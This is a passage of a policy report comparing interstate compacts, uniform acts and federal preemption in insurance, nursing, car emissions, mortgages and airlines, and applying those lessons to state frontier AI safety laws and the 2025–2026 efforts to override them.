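An insurer used to need approval from forty regulators to sell the same life insurance policy in forty states. The regulators' organization, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, created a compact in 2002 to let insurers file once. The compact covers life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care insurance (Hilton, 2021, *Delaware The 45th State To Join The Insurance Compact*).

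A new standard needs two-thirds of the votes on a management committee and then two-thirds in the full commission. The six members with the largest insurance markets have guaranteed seats on the committee, but each state has one vote in the full commission. A state's legislature can opt out of a standard. Its insurance regulator can also opt out by regulation, but must give notice within ten business days and find that the standard does not reasonably protect the state's residents.

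Insurers can still file with individual states, so a company can choose the compact's standard or a state's own law, whichever suits it. Surveyors have a similar choice between licensing in Victoria and in Western Australia.

The compact began operating in 2006 with 27 member states, which accounted for 40 percent of the country's insurance premiums. In 2021, Delaware became the 45th state to join. By then, Hilton wrote, new members were joining in only "a trickle".

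Most of the largest markets have stayed out of the Insurance Compact. California (9.8 percent), Florida (7.6 percent) and New York (6.6 percent) are not members, and together they account for nearly a quarter of national premiums, according to the Compact's figures. South Carolina was a member in 2021 but is no longer one.

The commission adopted new and amended standards for group insurance in 2025, according to the Insurance Compact's annual report. In 2026, Colorado requested an amendment to accommodate one of its own legal requirements, which would help it avoid opting out. The life insurers' trade group opposed the change, but two-thirds of the commission approved it, according to *Issue 63* of the Insurance Compact's newsletter. Under a unanimity rule, one state friendly to the industry could have blocked the amendment. The right to opt out also gave Colorado some leverage, since the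 other members wanted to keep the standards uniform.

### When a compact standard was weaker than state law

In January 2014, Amica Life Insurance sold a $500,000 policy in Colorado under the compact's standards. The policy excluded deaths by suicide in its first two years, but a Colorado statute allows this exclusion only in the first year. The policyholder died by suicide in the second year, and Amica refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

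The compact's standard only capped the exclusion at two years. Amica could have obeyed both rules by selling a policy with a one-year exclusion. The rules conflicted only if the compact gave insurers a right to use the full two years, regardless of what Colorado's legislature had decided.

A federal trial judge ruled that the interstate commission's rule overrode Colorado's statute. On appeal, the federal court asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could give the commission that much power. The court answered no in *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020). Under Colorado's constitution, only the legislature can make law. It can let an agency work out the details of a statute, but the agency's rules cannot override the statute. The court saw no reason to give an interstate agency more power than a Colorado one.

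Amica replied that the legislature had agreed to the compact and could have opted out of the standard. The court pointed out that opting out works only for the future, so the weaker rule would still have applied until the legislature acted. It also doubted that the opt-out gave real protection, because a standard could take effect while the legislature was not in session. Colorado's insurance commissioner had a vote on the commission, but this did not matter because a commissioner who wants to change a statute has to ask the legislature.

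Squire Patton Boggs' *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020) warned that the ruling put the compact's standards in doubt, at least in Colorado. Folker's *Supreme Court Issues Life Insurance Opinion* (2020) reported that Timothy Garvey, a lawyer for the state's trial lawyers' association, praised the justices for protecting even a "relatively minor and obscure rule". But the court limited its decision to compacts that Congress has not approved, and courts in other states can read their own constitutions differently.

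The same reasoning would protect a state with strict frontier AI laws. Suppose New York joined a compact without congressional approval and the commission set a seven-day deadline for incident reports. If New York's courts agreed with Colorado's, developers would still have to meet the 72-hour deadline in New York's statute. Rules written by New York's new AI office would be less secure, because the Colorado decision protects only statutes.

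The reasoning could also stop a commission from improving the law. The 10^26-operation threshold is in the statutes of all three states, so a commission could not replace it with a better test on its own authority. The legislatures would have to expressly authorize the commission to replace the threshold and set limits on how it does so. Colorado's court has long allowed that kind of delegation.

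### The Nurse Licensure Compact

Under the nursing compact, a nurse who lives in a member state can get a multistate license there and work in every other member state without a second license. The nurse must still follow the law of the state where the patient is, according to the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Nursing's *The Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC)*. The compact therefore applies the home state's rules to entry into the profession and the host state's rules to the work, much as Australia's automatic scheme does.

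The original nurse licensing compact, which began in 2000, had few common entry requirements. Not all members checked applicants' criminal records. In 1999, the attorney general of Kansas advised that the state could not legally join, because it would have to admit nurses even if their home state required only "a correspondence course in aroma therapy". Ohio stayed out partly because most members did not share its ban on licensing people convicted of crimes such as murder and rape.

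ProPublica's *Troubled Nurses Skip From State to State Under Compact* describes both objections. Its reporters examined disciplinary records from five member states and found four dozen nurses whose home licenses showed no discipline for months or longer after another member state barred them. One nurse lost a hospital job in Wisconsin for stealing painkillers, then used his multistate license to work in North Carolina. North Carolina barred him in 2008, but he could have worked in any other member state until Wisconsin revoked his license about three months later.

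Four dozen is a small number for a compact that then covered 24 states. But its officials did not track how often home states punished misconduct committed elsewhere, so nobody knew how common the problem was. Separate licensing had failures too. California, which was not a member, found that 3,500 of its nurses had clean California licenses even though other states had disciplined them.

The compact had 24 members by 2010 and gained only one more in the next five years. American Nurse's *Enhanced Nurse Licensure Compact* attributes the slowdown mainly to the lack of uniform criminal background checks. In 2013, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which represents the regulators, decided to rewrite the compact, according to WCET's *Enhanced Nurse Licensure Compact* (2015). The new version took effect in January 2018.

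NCSBN's *Uniform Licensure Requirements for a Multistate License* lists eleven requirements, including passing a national exam and a fingerprint-based background check and having no felony convictions. The Alabama Board of Nursing's *NLC Uniform Licensure Requirements* (2023) adds that applicants must still meet their home state's own requirements and must have graduated from an approved or independently verified program. The enhanced Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC) also let a host state withdraw a nurse's right to work there during an investigation, according to NCSBN's *Key Provisions of the Enhanced NLC*. Nurses who already held a multistate license could keep it under a grandfathering clause described in NCSBN's *Leader to Leader* (2017).

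Nine states joined in the two years after the rewrite. Kansas, Ohio and Alabama are now members, although Alabama's nursing board had criticized the original compact to ProPublica. By 2026, 43 states and territories had enacted the revised compact. Its supporters had a reason to raise the entry standard because strict states had refused to join.

Member states can still add duties outside the compact's common text. When Washington joined in 2023, it created reporting requirements for hospitals that employ nurses (Washington State Hospital Association, *New Law*).

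### Whether nurses moved and patients were safer

Studies disagree on whether the compact helped nurses work across state lines. DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, used census data on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers from 1990 to 2012. They compared nurses in states that joined with nurses in states that did not, before and after the compact took effect. To account for wider trends in health care jobs, they also compared nurses with health workers outside the compact. They found no effect on employment, hours, earnings or work across state lines, even in counties that bordered another member state.

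Other researchers found more movement. Brookings' *Nurse licensure compacts before, during, and after COVID* cites a study by Shakya, Ghosh and Norris in which nurses in the compact were 11 percent more likely to move and work in other member states. Marquiss (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Occupational Licensing Reforms in the Healthcare Sector*, also found that the compact made moving easier, but that it reduced nurses' employment and wages. The studies measure different things. DePasquale and Stange's data also end well before the compact was rewritten, so its effect may be larger now.

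The evidence about patients is weaker. *Nurse Staffing and Patient Outcomes During a Natural Disaster* (Li and Cimiotti, 2021) found that unemployed nurses in Pennsylvania could have helped nearby hospitals in a disaster if licensing rules had allowed it. *Patient Outcomes, Inpatient Costs, and Hospital Performance During a Disaster* (Cimiotti, 2021), a related study of Hurricane Sandy, covered 87,701 patients at 72 hospitals. This research supports a wider compact as a way to get staff quickly but does not test whether patients fared better in states that had joined.

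*Association of Travel Nursing With Quality Outcomes in Hospitalized Patients* (2026) examined one large hospital from 2019 to 2023 and linked heavier use of travel nurses to more complications. Hospitals often hire travel nurses when they are already short of staff, so the shortage itself may have caused the complications. The study is also weak evidence about the compact, because a travel nurse may hold an ordinary license from the hospital's state.

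### How the two compacts affected standards

One might expect a commission that needs broad support to choose a middle standard that most members already accept. The insurance compact's two-year limit fits this prediction, since most American states use the same limit. Colorado had a stricter rule, and its residents would have lost protection if the court had not intervened.

The nursing compact does not fit as well. At first it had almost no common minimum, so patients in a state with strict standards were only as protected as the weakest member's standards allowed. The revised compact required more than some members had, probably because the harm was easy to see. Regulators and reporters could name nurses who had moved from state to state, whereas few families discover how long their life insurance policy excludes suicide. An AI compact would probably face less of this pressure, because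 incident reports are confidential.

Revision was slow only when the rule was part of the compact's own text. Nursing regulators took about five years to replace their compact after deciding to rewrite it, because each legislature had to pass the new version. Rhode Island, a member since 2008, did not join the new version in 2018 but has since done so. The insurance commission, by contrast, can change a standard with a vote. An AI compact with a computing threshold in its text would be slow to revise in the same way as the nursing compact, and the threshold could be out of date before the last state had passed it.

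Both cases support the prediction that large states stay out. California and New York belong to neither compact, and Illinois is also outside the nursing one, according to *43 places where nurses can earn a multistate license* (Becker's Hospital Review). Their reasons are not always about safety. Brookings reports that opponents on nursing boards feared lower standards, weak discipline, and the loss of license revenue and control, while unions feared that nurses from elsewhere would push down wages.

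An AI compact without California, New York and Illinois would mostly join states that have no frontier AI law to enforce. Those three could form their own compact, which would be easy to draft because their statutes are similar, but it would add little to developers' existing duties. Its main benefit would be a shared staff of inspectors, which none of the three has.

### Uniform acts and joint enforcement for AI

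No interstate compact on frontier AI appears to have reached a state legislature by early December 2026. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word more loosely, calling for an agreement between the states and the federal government in which strong federal standards preserve state authority. Legislators from different states also coordinate informally, as in the group described in Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), but they cannot bind their states.

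States would also have to amend their existing laws before a developer could follow a compact commission's rule in place of a state's. The equivalence clauses in those laws accept only federal standards, as Morrison Foerster explains. If Congress approved the compact, a developer might argue that it had become a federal standard, but no court has considered that argument.

States can get matching laws without an interstate commission by passing a uniform act. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, drafts a text and asks legislatures to adopt it. By 1959, 41 states had passed a uniform act that let courts summon witnesses from other states, and the Supreme Court upheld it although Congress had not given its consent. A uniform act can also become part of a compact. The tax compact includes a 1957 act on dividing a company's income among states.

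Each state can change the text of a uniform act, either to strengthen its duties or to remove them. Every state except New York adopted the Uniform Law Commission's 1999 act on electronic transactions, but legislatures largely ignored its 2021 privacy act and copied Virginia's law instead. For frontier AI, a uniform act would be most useful for replacing the computing threshold that the three states share.

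State attorneys general can cooperate without new legislation. In April 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of seven states, including Republican-led Indiana, formed a group to share expertise and coordinate privacy investigations. That September, officials from California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly contacted companies that appeared to ignore consumers' requests not to sell their data. Each state used its own privacy law, so none had to lower its standard to take part.

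Attorneys general could enforce the frontier AI laws in the same way. If a developer took five days to report an incident, New York and Illinois could investigate together and each seek its own penalty, while California would have no case because its deadline is 15 days. But officials can drop this cooperation after an election. It also starts only once someone suspects a violation, and confidentiality rules may stop the states from sharing incident reports.

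The tax compact is a more permanent form of cooperation. Its commission audits a company once for all the states that ask, and it can seek a court order for documents in any state that has adopted that part of the compact. Each state then applies its own tax law to what the auditors find. A similar body for AI could examine a developer's records once on behalf of California, New York and Illinois, and each state would then decide whether the developer had broken its law.

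## How federal preemption works and what it did in other fields

States decide whether to copy a neighbor's law or join a compact, but Congress can override state law without their consent. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The effect on standards depends on how much state law Congress displaces and what, if anything, replaces it.

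### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws that statute overrides. For example, the federal law on medical devices bars states from setting requirements that differ from the federal ones.

Courts can also find that a federal law overrides state law even without a preemption clause. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. In the 1980s, a federal rule let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that faulted Honda for selling a 1987 car without a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice. Similarly, if Congress let AI developers choose their own safety tests, a state that required a particular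 test might lose in court even if the federal law had no preemption clause.

In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left no room for state laws in the same field. That field usually covers only part of what states might regulate about a technology. *AI Federalism* (2025), by Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of nuclear power. Courts have held that federal law overrides state laws that regulate how nuclear plants are built and operated, as well as state laws motivated by fear of radiation, but many other state laws on the plants still apply. In 1983, the Supreme Court let California stop approving new plants until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reason was economic.

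A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. The Federal Communications Commission tried to override state laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks. A federal appeals court ruled against the agency in 2016 because Congress had never specifically authorized it to preempt them, according to Brookings' *Why national preemption has become a technology policy flash point*.

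The same federal duty can raise or lower standards, depending on whether Congress makes it a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report AI incidents within seven days. As a floor, this would shorten California's 15-day deadline and leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois in place. As a ceiling, it would make the deadline seven days everywhere, so New York and Illinois would lose their stricter rules. A moratorium on state laws with no federal rule would leave developers with no deadline.

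Congress cannot simply order states not to pass laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* that a preemption law must be part of a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Congress might meet this test by giving developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, but a bare ban on state AI laws would be open to challenge.

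A moratorium can also last much longer than Congress first intended. In 1998, Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Congress can also pressure states by attaching conditions to federal money. In 1984, it threatened to withhold part of the highway funding of any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1987, and every state had complied by 1988. This is not strictly preemption, because a state can refuse the money and keep its law. According to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), Congress must authorize the condition, relate it to the purpose of the funding and state it clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. A president therefore cannot create conditions by executive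 order.

### Whether state AI laws burden interstate commerce

State laws face another limit even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down a state law that favors local companies over out-of-state ones. They can also strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test known as *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case.

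*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Producers complained that California was dictating how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina raised their animals. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Producers could change all their farms, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there, and the Court did not think the cost of those choices made the law unconstitutional. Four justices dissented, pointing to an estimated 9.2 percent rise in costs and to effects on farmers who never sold in California.

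The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argues that many state AI laws would fail even after *Ross*. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and Ramaswamy, who work at the firm, contend that start-ups lack the choices that pork producers had. A developer that publishes an open-source model cannot stop someone in New York from using it. A company also cannot write a risk assessment that covers only its New York business, and it cannot raise its price if its product is free. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that the laws have much local benefit, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a harmful product.

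An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the Constitution treats states as equals, so the size of California's economy should not give it authority over people elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI laws, unlike laws on pork, affect speech as well as commerce.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies that, under *Ross*, differences between state laws are a normal part of federalism. It also argues that older internet cases are out of date. In 1997, a federal judge struck down a New York law on online material partly because websites could not tell where their visitors were. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages and recognized how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. Companies can now switch features on or off by state,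 so one state's strict law need not change the product everywhere.

This reply works well for a law that restricts a chatbot's features, but less well for the frontier laws, because a developer cannot easily confine a risk assessment to one state. *Ross* is the better defense of those laws, because it allows a state to set conditions for selling there even if companies respond by changing what they do elsewhere. The argument about start-ups is also weak here, because the revenue threshold spares them the heaviest duties. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before New York narrowed its law and dropped the ban on risky releases, the provision they most feared.

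The law is still unsettled on whether a separate rule bars state laws with effects outside the state. Denning (2023), a law professor, concludes that *Ross* ended that rule, although *Pike* balancing survives. But Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law in 2025 because it controlled the prices of drug sales made in other states. New York's frontier law is easier to defend on this point because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

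A challenger also needs evidence that the burden is clearly excessive. In *The Evidence Gap* (2026), Ramaswamy and Perault complain that judges rarely have reliable figures for the costs or benefits of state AI laws, and want federal offices to produce them. Until someone does, the lack of evidence mostly helps the states, because the challenger has to prove its case. xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act under the Commerce Clause in April 2026, but the state replaced the act a month later.

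Some opponents of state regulation are already looking for alternatives to the current doctrine. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors a moratorium on state AI laws, says in *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) that the courts have retreated and that Congress and the executive branch must act. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a new constitutional test, partly because *Ross* narrowed the old one. A court might still strike down an unusually burdensome state law, but Congress is a much greater threat to the three frontier laws.

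### How the Clean Air Act let California go further

Congress has sometimes overridden most states while letting one state try its own rules. California began limiting car pollution before the federal government did. When other states started to consider their own limits, carmakers asked for a national standard. In 1967, Congress barred states from regulating emissions from new cars but let California apply for a waiver.

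*California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the waivers work. To get one, California must determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant the waiver unless that determination is arbitrary, California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards are inconsistent with the Clean Air Act. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and refused one in full only once.

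Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards without a waiver, as long as they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years to prepare. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. California's air agency estimated that states following its standards accounted for 39.7 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations and 25.4 percent of new heavy-duty ones.

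The requirement to copy California's standards exactly means a carmaker never faces more than two sets of rules, which Fu and Phillips-Robins say the industry learned to live with. It also allowed California's standards to lead to stricter federal ones over time. The first federal emission standards drew largely on California's. In 1988, the state required new cars to have devices that detect faults in their pollution controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. The EPA says new cars now emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models. California's example was only one cause of that improvement, and its effect is hard to separate from those of federal rules and better engineering.

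The arrangement depends on federal permission, and in 2025 the federal government withdrew some of it. California's newest car rule required electric vehicles to make up 35 percent of new sales in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The EPA relabeled the waivers for this rule and two truck rules as federal regulations. Congress could then use the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a simple majority cancel a recent federal regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the law did not apply to these waivers. Congress canceled all three anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025.

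California and ten other states sued the same day, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The main recent ruling, from July, concerned which trade groups could join it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and another two in July. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that sending the first four was probably unlawful and granted California a preliminary injunction. The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). In November, senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then, the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal the four waivers under the fast-track procedure (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California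 EPA waiver ruling*).

This kind of repeal is hard to reverse because after Congress cancels a regulation under the 1996 law, an agency cannot issue a similar one without new legislation. By contrast, the first Trump administration withdrew a California waiver on its own in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. If the 2025 resolutions survive in court, a future president who agrees with California may be unable to restore the state's authority without Congress.

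Congress could use the same model for AI by setting a national rule, letting one state set a stricter one, and letting other states adopt that state's rule. Developers would face at most two standards, and one state could keep improving its own. But an ordinary federal floor would better protect states' power to regulate, because they would not need permission to be stricter.

### What happened when national banks escaped state lending laws

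In mortgage lending, a federal agency removed strict state rules for national banks without an equally strict replacement. From 1999, many states passed predatory-lending laws that typically restricted high fees, penalties for repaying a loan early, and loans that borrowers could not afford. In February 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws, but independent mortgage companies still had to follow them.

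This gave researchers four groups to compare: national banks and independent companies, each in states with and without strict laws. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) covers about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages from 2002 to 2006. It counts a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, and adjusts for credit scores, local unemployment and house prices.

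They measured the odds of default for each group relative to national banks' loans in states without strict laws. They then calculated how much those relative odds changed after 2004:

preemption effect = change at national banks in strict states ÷ change at independent companies in strict states

Among fixed-rate refinancing loans from national banks, the odds of default in strict states were about 0.65 times those in other states before the exemption and 0.86 times after it, an increase of 32 percent. The same ratio rose by about 10 percent for independent companies. Dividing by that change, which is meant to remove general trends in the housing market, leaves a preemption effect of about 20 percent (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20).

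Ding and colleagues found that preemption had little or no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing and none on home-purchase loans. The result for home purchases makes sense because state laws mostly targeted refinancing, but the weak result for adjustable-rate refinancing is harder to explain. The method assumes that national banks and independent companies would have followed the same trend without preemption. The study is good evidence that preemption made some loans riskier, but it does not show that preemption caused the foreclosure crisis.

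The exemption also changed the behavior of lenders it did not cover. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019) found in *Partial deregulation and competition* that national banks made more loans with early repayment penalties after the exemption freed them from state law. Where those banks had a large market share, their competitors responded with risky features that state law did not restrict, such as letting borrowers put off repaying the principal, and attracted customers with low introductory rates. An AI law that exempted only some developers from state rules could put similar pressure on the rest.

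The harm took time to appear. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) estimated that the exemption increased annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. House prices and local employment grew faster, and fewer borrowers fell behind on their payments, but delinquencies rose in the bust that followed. Someone who judged the policy in 2006 might have called it a success, so a few years without visible harm after preempting AI safety laws would not prove that those laws had been unnecessary.

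The exemption had some benefits. *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004), a paper from the OCC, which issued the exemption, examined how bank shares reacted to the news. The results suggested that state lending laws had most burdened smaller companies operating in several states. But share prices reflect what investors expect to gain, and borrowers' losses came later. In 2010, after the crash, Congress narrowed the exemption and made national banks' subsidiaries follow state law again.

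### Airline deregulation

Congress can also preempt state rules because it has decided that nobody should regulate. Before 1978, a federal board controlled the fares and routes of airlines that flew between states. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control, and economists found that they charged much less on comparable routes. This difference helped persuade Congress that federal control was keeping fares high.

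The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out most federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Without that ban, states could have reimposed the limits Congress was removing. Federal safety rules stayed in force. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that median fares had fallen by almost 40 percent since 1980, after adjusting for inflation. More efficient aircraft explain some of the drop, but most economists credit competition with a large part of it.

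Bullock presents the Airline Deregulation Act as a model of narrow preemption. It left many state laws in place, including those on damaged luggage, airport zoning and airport security staff. But courts later read its preemption clause more broadly than its three subjects, airline rates, routes and services, suggest. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because the advertisements relate to rates. A narrow-looking clause in a federal AI law could similarly block state action that Congress had not discussed.

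### Should federal preemption go only as far as federal rules?

Bullock argues that the United States has always divided authority over new technologies step by step. Cities regulated electricity first, when power plants could serve only customers a few miles away. States began taking over in 1907. In 1935, after power had begun to travel long distances, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales. States still license electricians and regulate what households pay. Bullock says nobody could have drawn these boundaries sensibly in the 1880s because nobody knew what the industry would become.

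From this history, Bullock concludes that preemption should be only as broad as the federal rules that accompany it. If Congress passed transparency duties and whistleblower protections for frontier developers, it could override state laws on those two subjects but not state laws on self-driving cars. Congress could also deregulate a subject, as it did with air fares, but only after deciding that neither level of government should regulate it. Bullock suggests limiting AI preemption to about two years at a time, since ChatGPT had been released less than three years before the article appeared.

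Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, provide a useful test of this argument because they examined several of the same technologies separately.

| Field | What prompted Congress | Federal rule | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, 1958 | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft | One set of rules for the national airspace | Regulate matters outside the control of flights |
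| Car emissions, 1965–1967 | Other states considering limits like California's | National emission standards | California could seek a waiver |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Many competing state bills | Strict national labels | Enforce the federal rule but not change it |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's labeling law | A much weaker national label | Set no labeling rules of their own |

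The history of preemption in other fields largely supports Bullock. Congress usually replaced the state laws it overrode with a federal rule, seldom took over a whole policy area, and often adjusted the boundary between federal and state authority later. Nuclear power fits less well, because the federal government began with a monopoly in 1946 and gave states a limited role only in 1959. So the usual American pattern is not the only one that can work, although Bullock calls it the only sensible approach.

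The Vermont case shows a bigger gap in the matching principle, which limits how many subjects the states lose but doesn't ensure that the federal rule is as strong as theirs. Congress replaced a state labeling law with a federal one of almost the same scope, but companies then had to tell shoppers much less. The weaker label probably made nobody less safe, because experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. A weak federal transparency law for AI could also match the scope of the state laws it replaced, while removing duties that do matter.

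The nutrition labels turned out better because Congress wrote strict rules and let states enforce them, so state officials could act if federal enforcement was slow. Fu and Phillips-Robins also note that federal control does not always mean light regulation. Critics of the federal drug and nuclear regulators usually accuse them of being too strict.

### The case for acting before state laws take hold

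In *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, ICLE argues that waiting also has drawbacks, because each new state law adds fixed compliance costs and risks making conflicts between laws permanent. Once companies have hired compliance staff and agencies have built programs around a law, many people have a reason to keep it. On this view, a temporary moratorium would give Congress time to design a good national system before flawed state systems become entrenched.

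Bullock accepts that early regulation can lock in bad rules and calls this a reasonable argument for early preemption. History offers some support for this argument. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has been most likely to act after conflicting laws start to multiply but before they become deeply entrenched. Congress could not easily remove California's car rules even in 1967, and the exception it made has lasted almost sixty years. The computing threshold that the three frontier AI laws share could be similarly hard to remove.

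But many of the laws that ICLE feared never became entrenched. Of the six states on its list, Virginia saw its bill vetoed by the governor, Texas narrowed its bill before passing it, New York rewrote its act before it took effect, and Colorado replaced its act. States can evidently correct their own laws while the costs are still mostly predictions.

A federal ceiling can also lock in a mistake and prevent states from trying something else. Bullock argues that a moratorium also makes a good federal law less likely, because companies that have already escaped state regulation have less reason to accept federal rules in exchange. And if no state law is in force, Congress has no state experience to learn from. It learned about car pollution from California and about air fares from two states where the federal board had no control.

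The argument for early action is strongest where duties actually conflict and the market is national. Fu and Phillips-Robins think AI model development is the best candidate for federal rules, because companies sell the same models everywhere and the federal government has more expertise in national security. But in September 2025 they found that state laws were not conflicting as feared. The three frontier laws enacted since then mostly require the same things.

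### Which forms raise standards and which freeze them

Standards have the best chance of rising and not falling back if federal law sets a floor, a minimum that states can exceed without permission. Congress can later adopt the state rules that work, and if a future administration stops enforcing the federal minimum, the state laws remain. Ding and colleagues recommended a floor for mortgages for this reason. A floor does not guarantee that standards will rise, however, since some states have barred their own environmental agencies from exceeding federal requirements.

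The California waiver made vehicle emissions standards progressively stricter for decades while allowing only two sets of them, but a hostile administration or a simple majority in Congress could overturn the stricter set. A similar arrangement for AI would be safer if the law automatically let the stricter state set its own standards, without a waiver that officials could later withdraw.

A ceiling fixes standards at whatever level Congress chooses. That level can be high, as with nutrition labels, but a fixed level suits AI poorly because models change much faster than food. The ceiling would do less damage if Congress set an expiry date for the preemption, let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard and gave an agency the power to tighten it.

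Standards are most likely to fall when preemption removes state duties and no adequate federal duty replaces them, as happened with mortgages. A moratorium on AI safety laws would have this effect from its first day. Airline deregulation is the best precedent for removing rules without replacing them, but Congress had decades of experience with fare controls and could compare federally controlled fares with lower fares on flights within two states. It has far less experience with frontier AI laws, the first of which took effect in 2026.

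## Attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Congress came close to banning state AI laws for ten years without putting a federal safety rule in their place. Republican leaders, the White House and a bipartisan group in the House have since made further attempts, and the later ones offered more federal oversight in return. None had become law by early December 2026, and the leading bills in Congress would no longer override stricter state laws.

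### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions, but not general laws such as those against fraud. No state had a frontier safety law yet, but the ban would have left little reason to pass one before 2035. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

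Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill with a simple majority, using a procedure reserved for measures that affect the federal budget. A ban on state laws did not obviously qualify. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban to make compliance with the moratorium a condition for states to receive money from a federal broadband program. The committee later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund, but opponents feared that the wording could still put the program's full $42 billion at risk.

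Seventeen Republican governors and forty attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

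Blackburn objected to the moratorium mainly because states would lose their protections before Congress had passed any of its own. She did not oppose national rules in general, and later drafted a federal law whose full name refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, it would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and to assess risks regularly.

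### The defense bill and the December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried again that November, circulating new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, and President Trump publicly supported the idea. But the leaders never agreed on federal rules to offer in exchange, and many of the moratorium's opponents, including Republicans, objected again. In early December, Scalise said they would look for another bill.

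On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding to oppose state AI laws, because it could not cancel them by itself. It directed the Justice Department to create the task force that now challenges state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose leftover broadband money. The order also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their existing powers could override state laws.

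In return, states received only a promise that the White House would propose legislation. The order remains in effect, but a court can reject the task force's arguments, and the funding conditions are weak unless Congress has authorized them.

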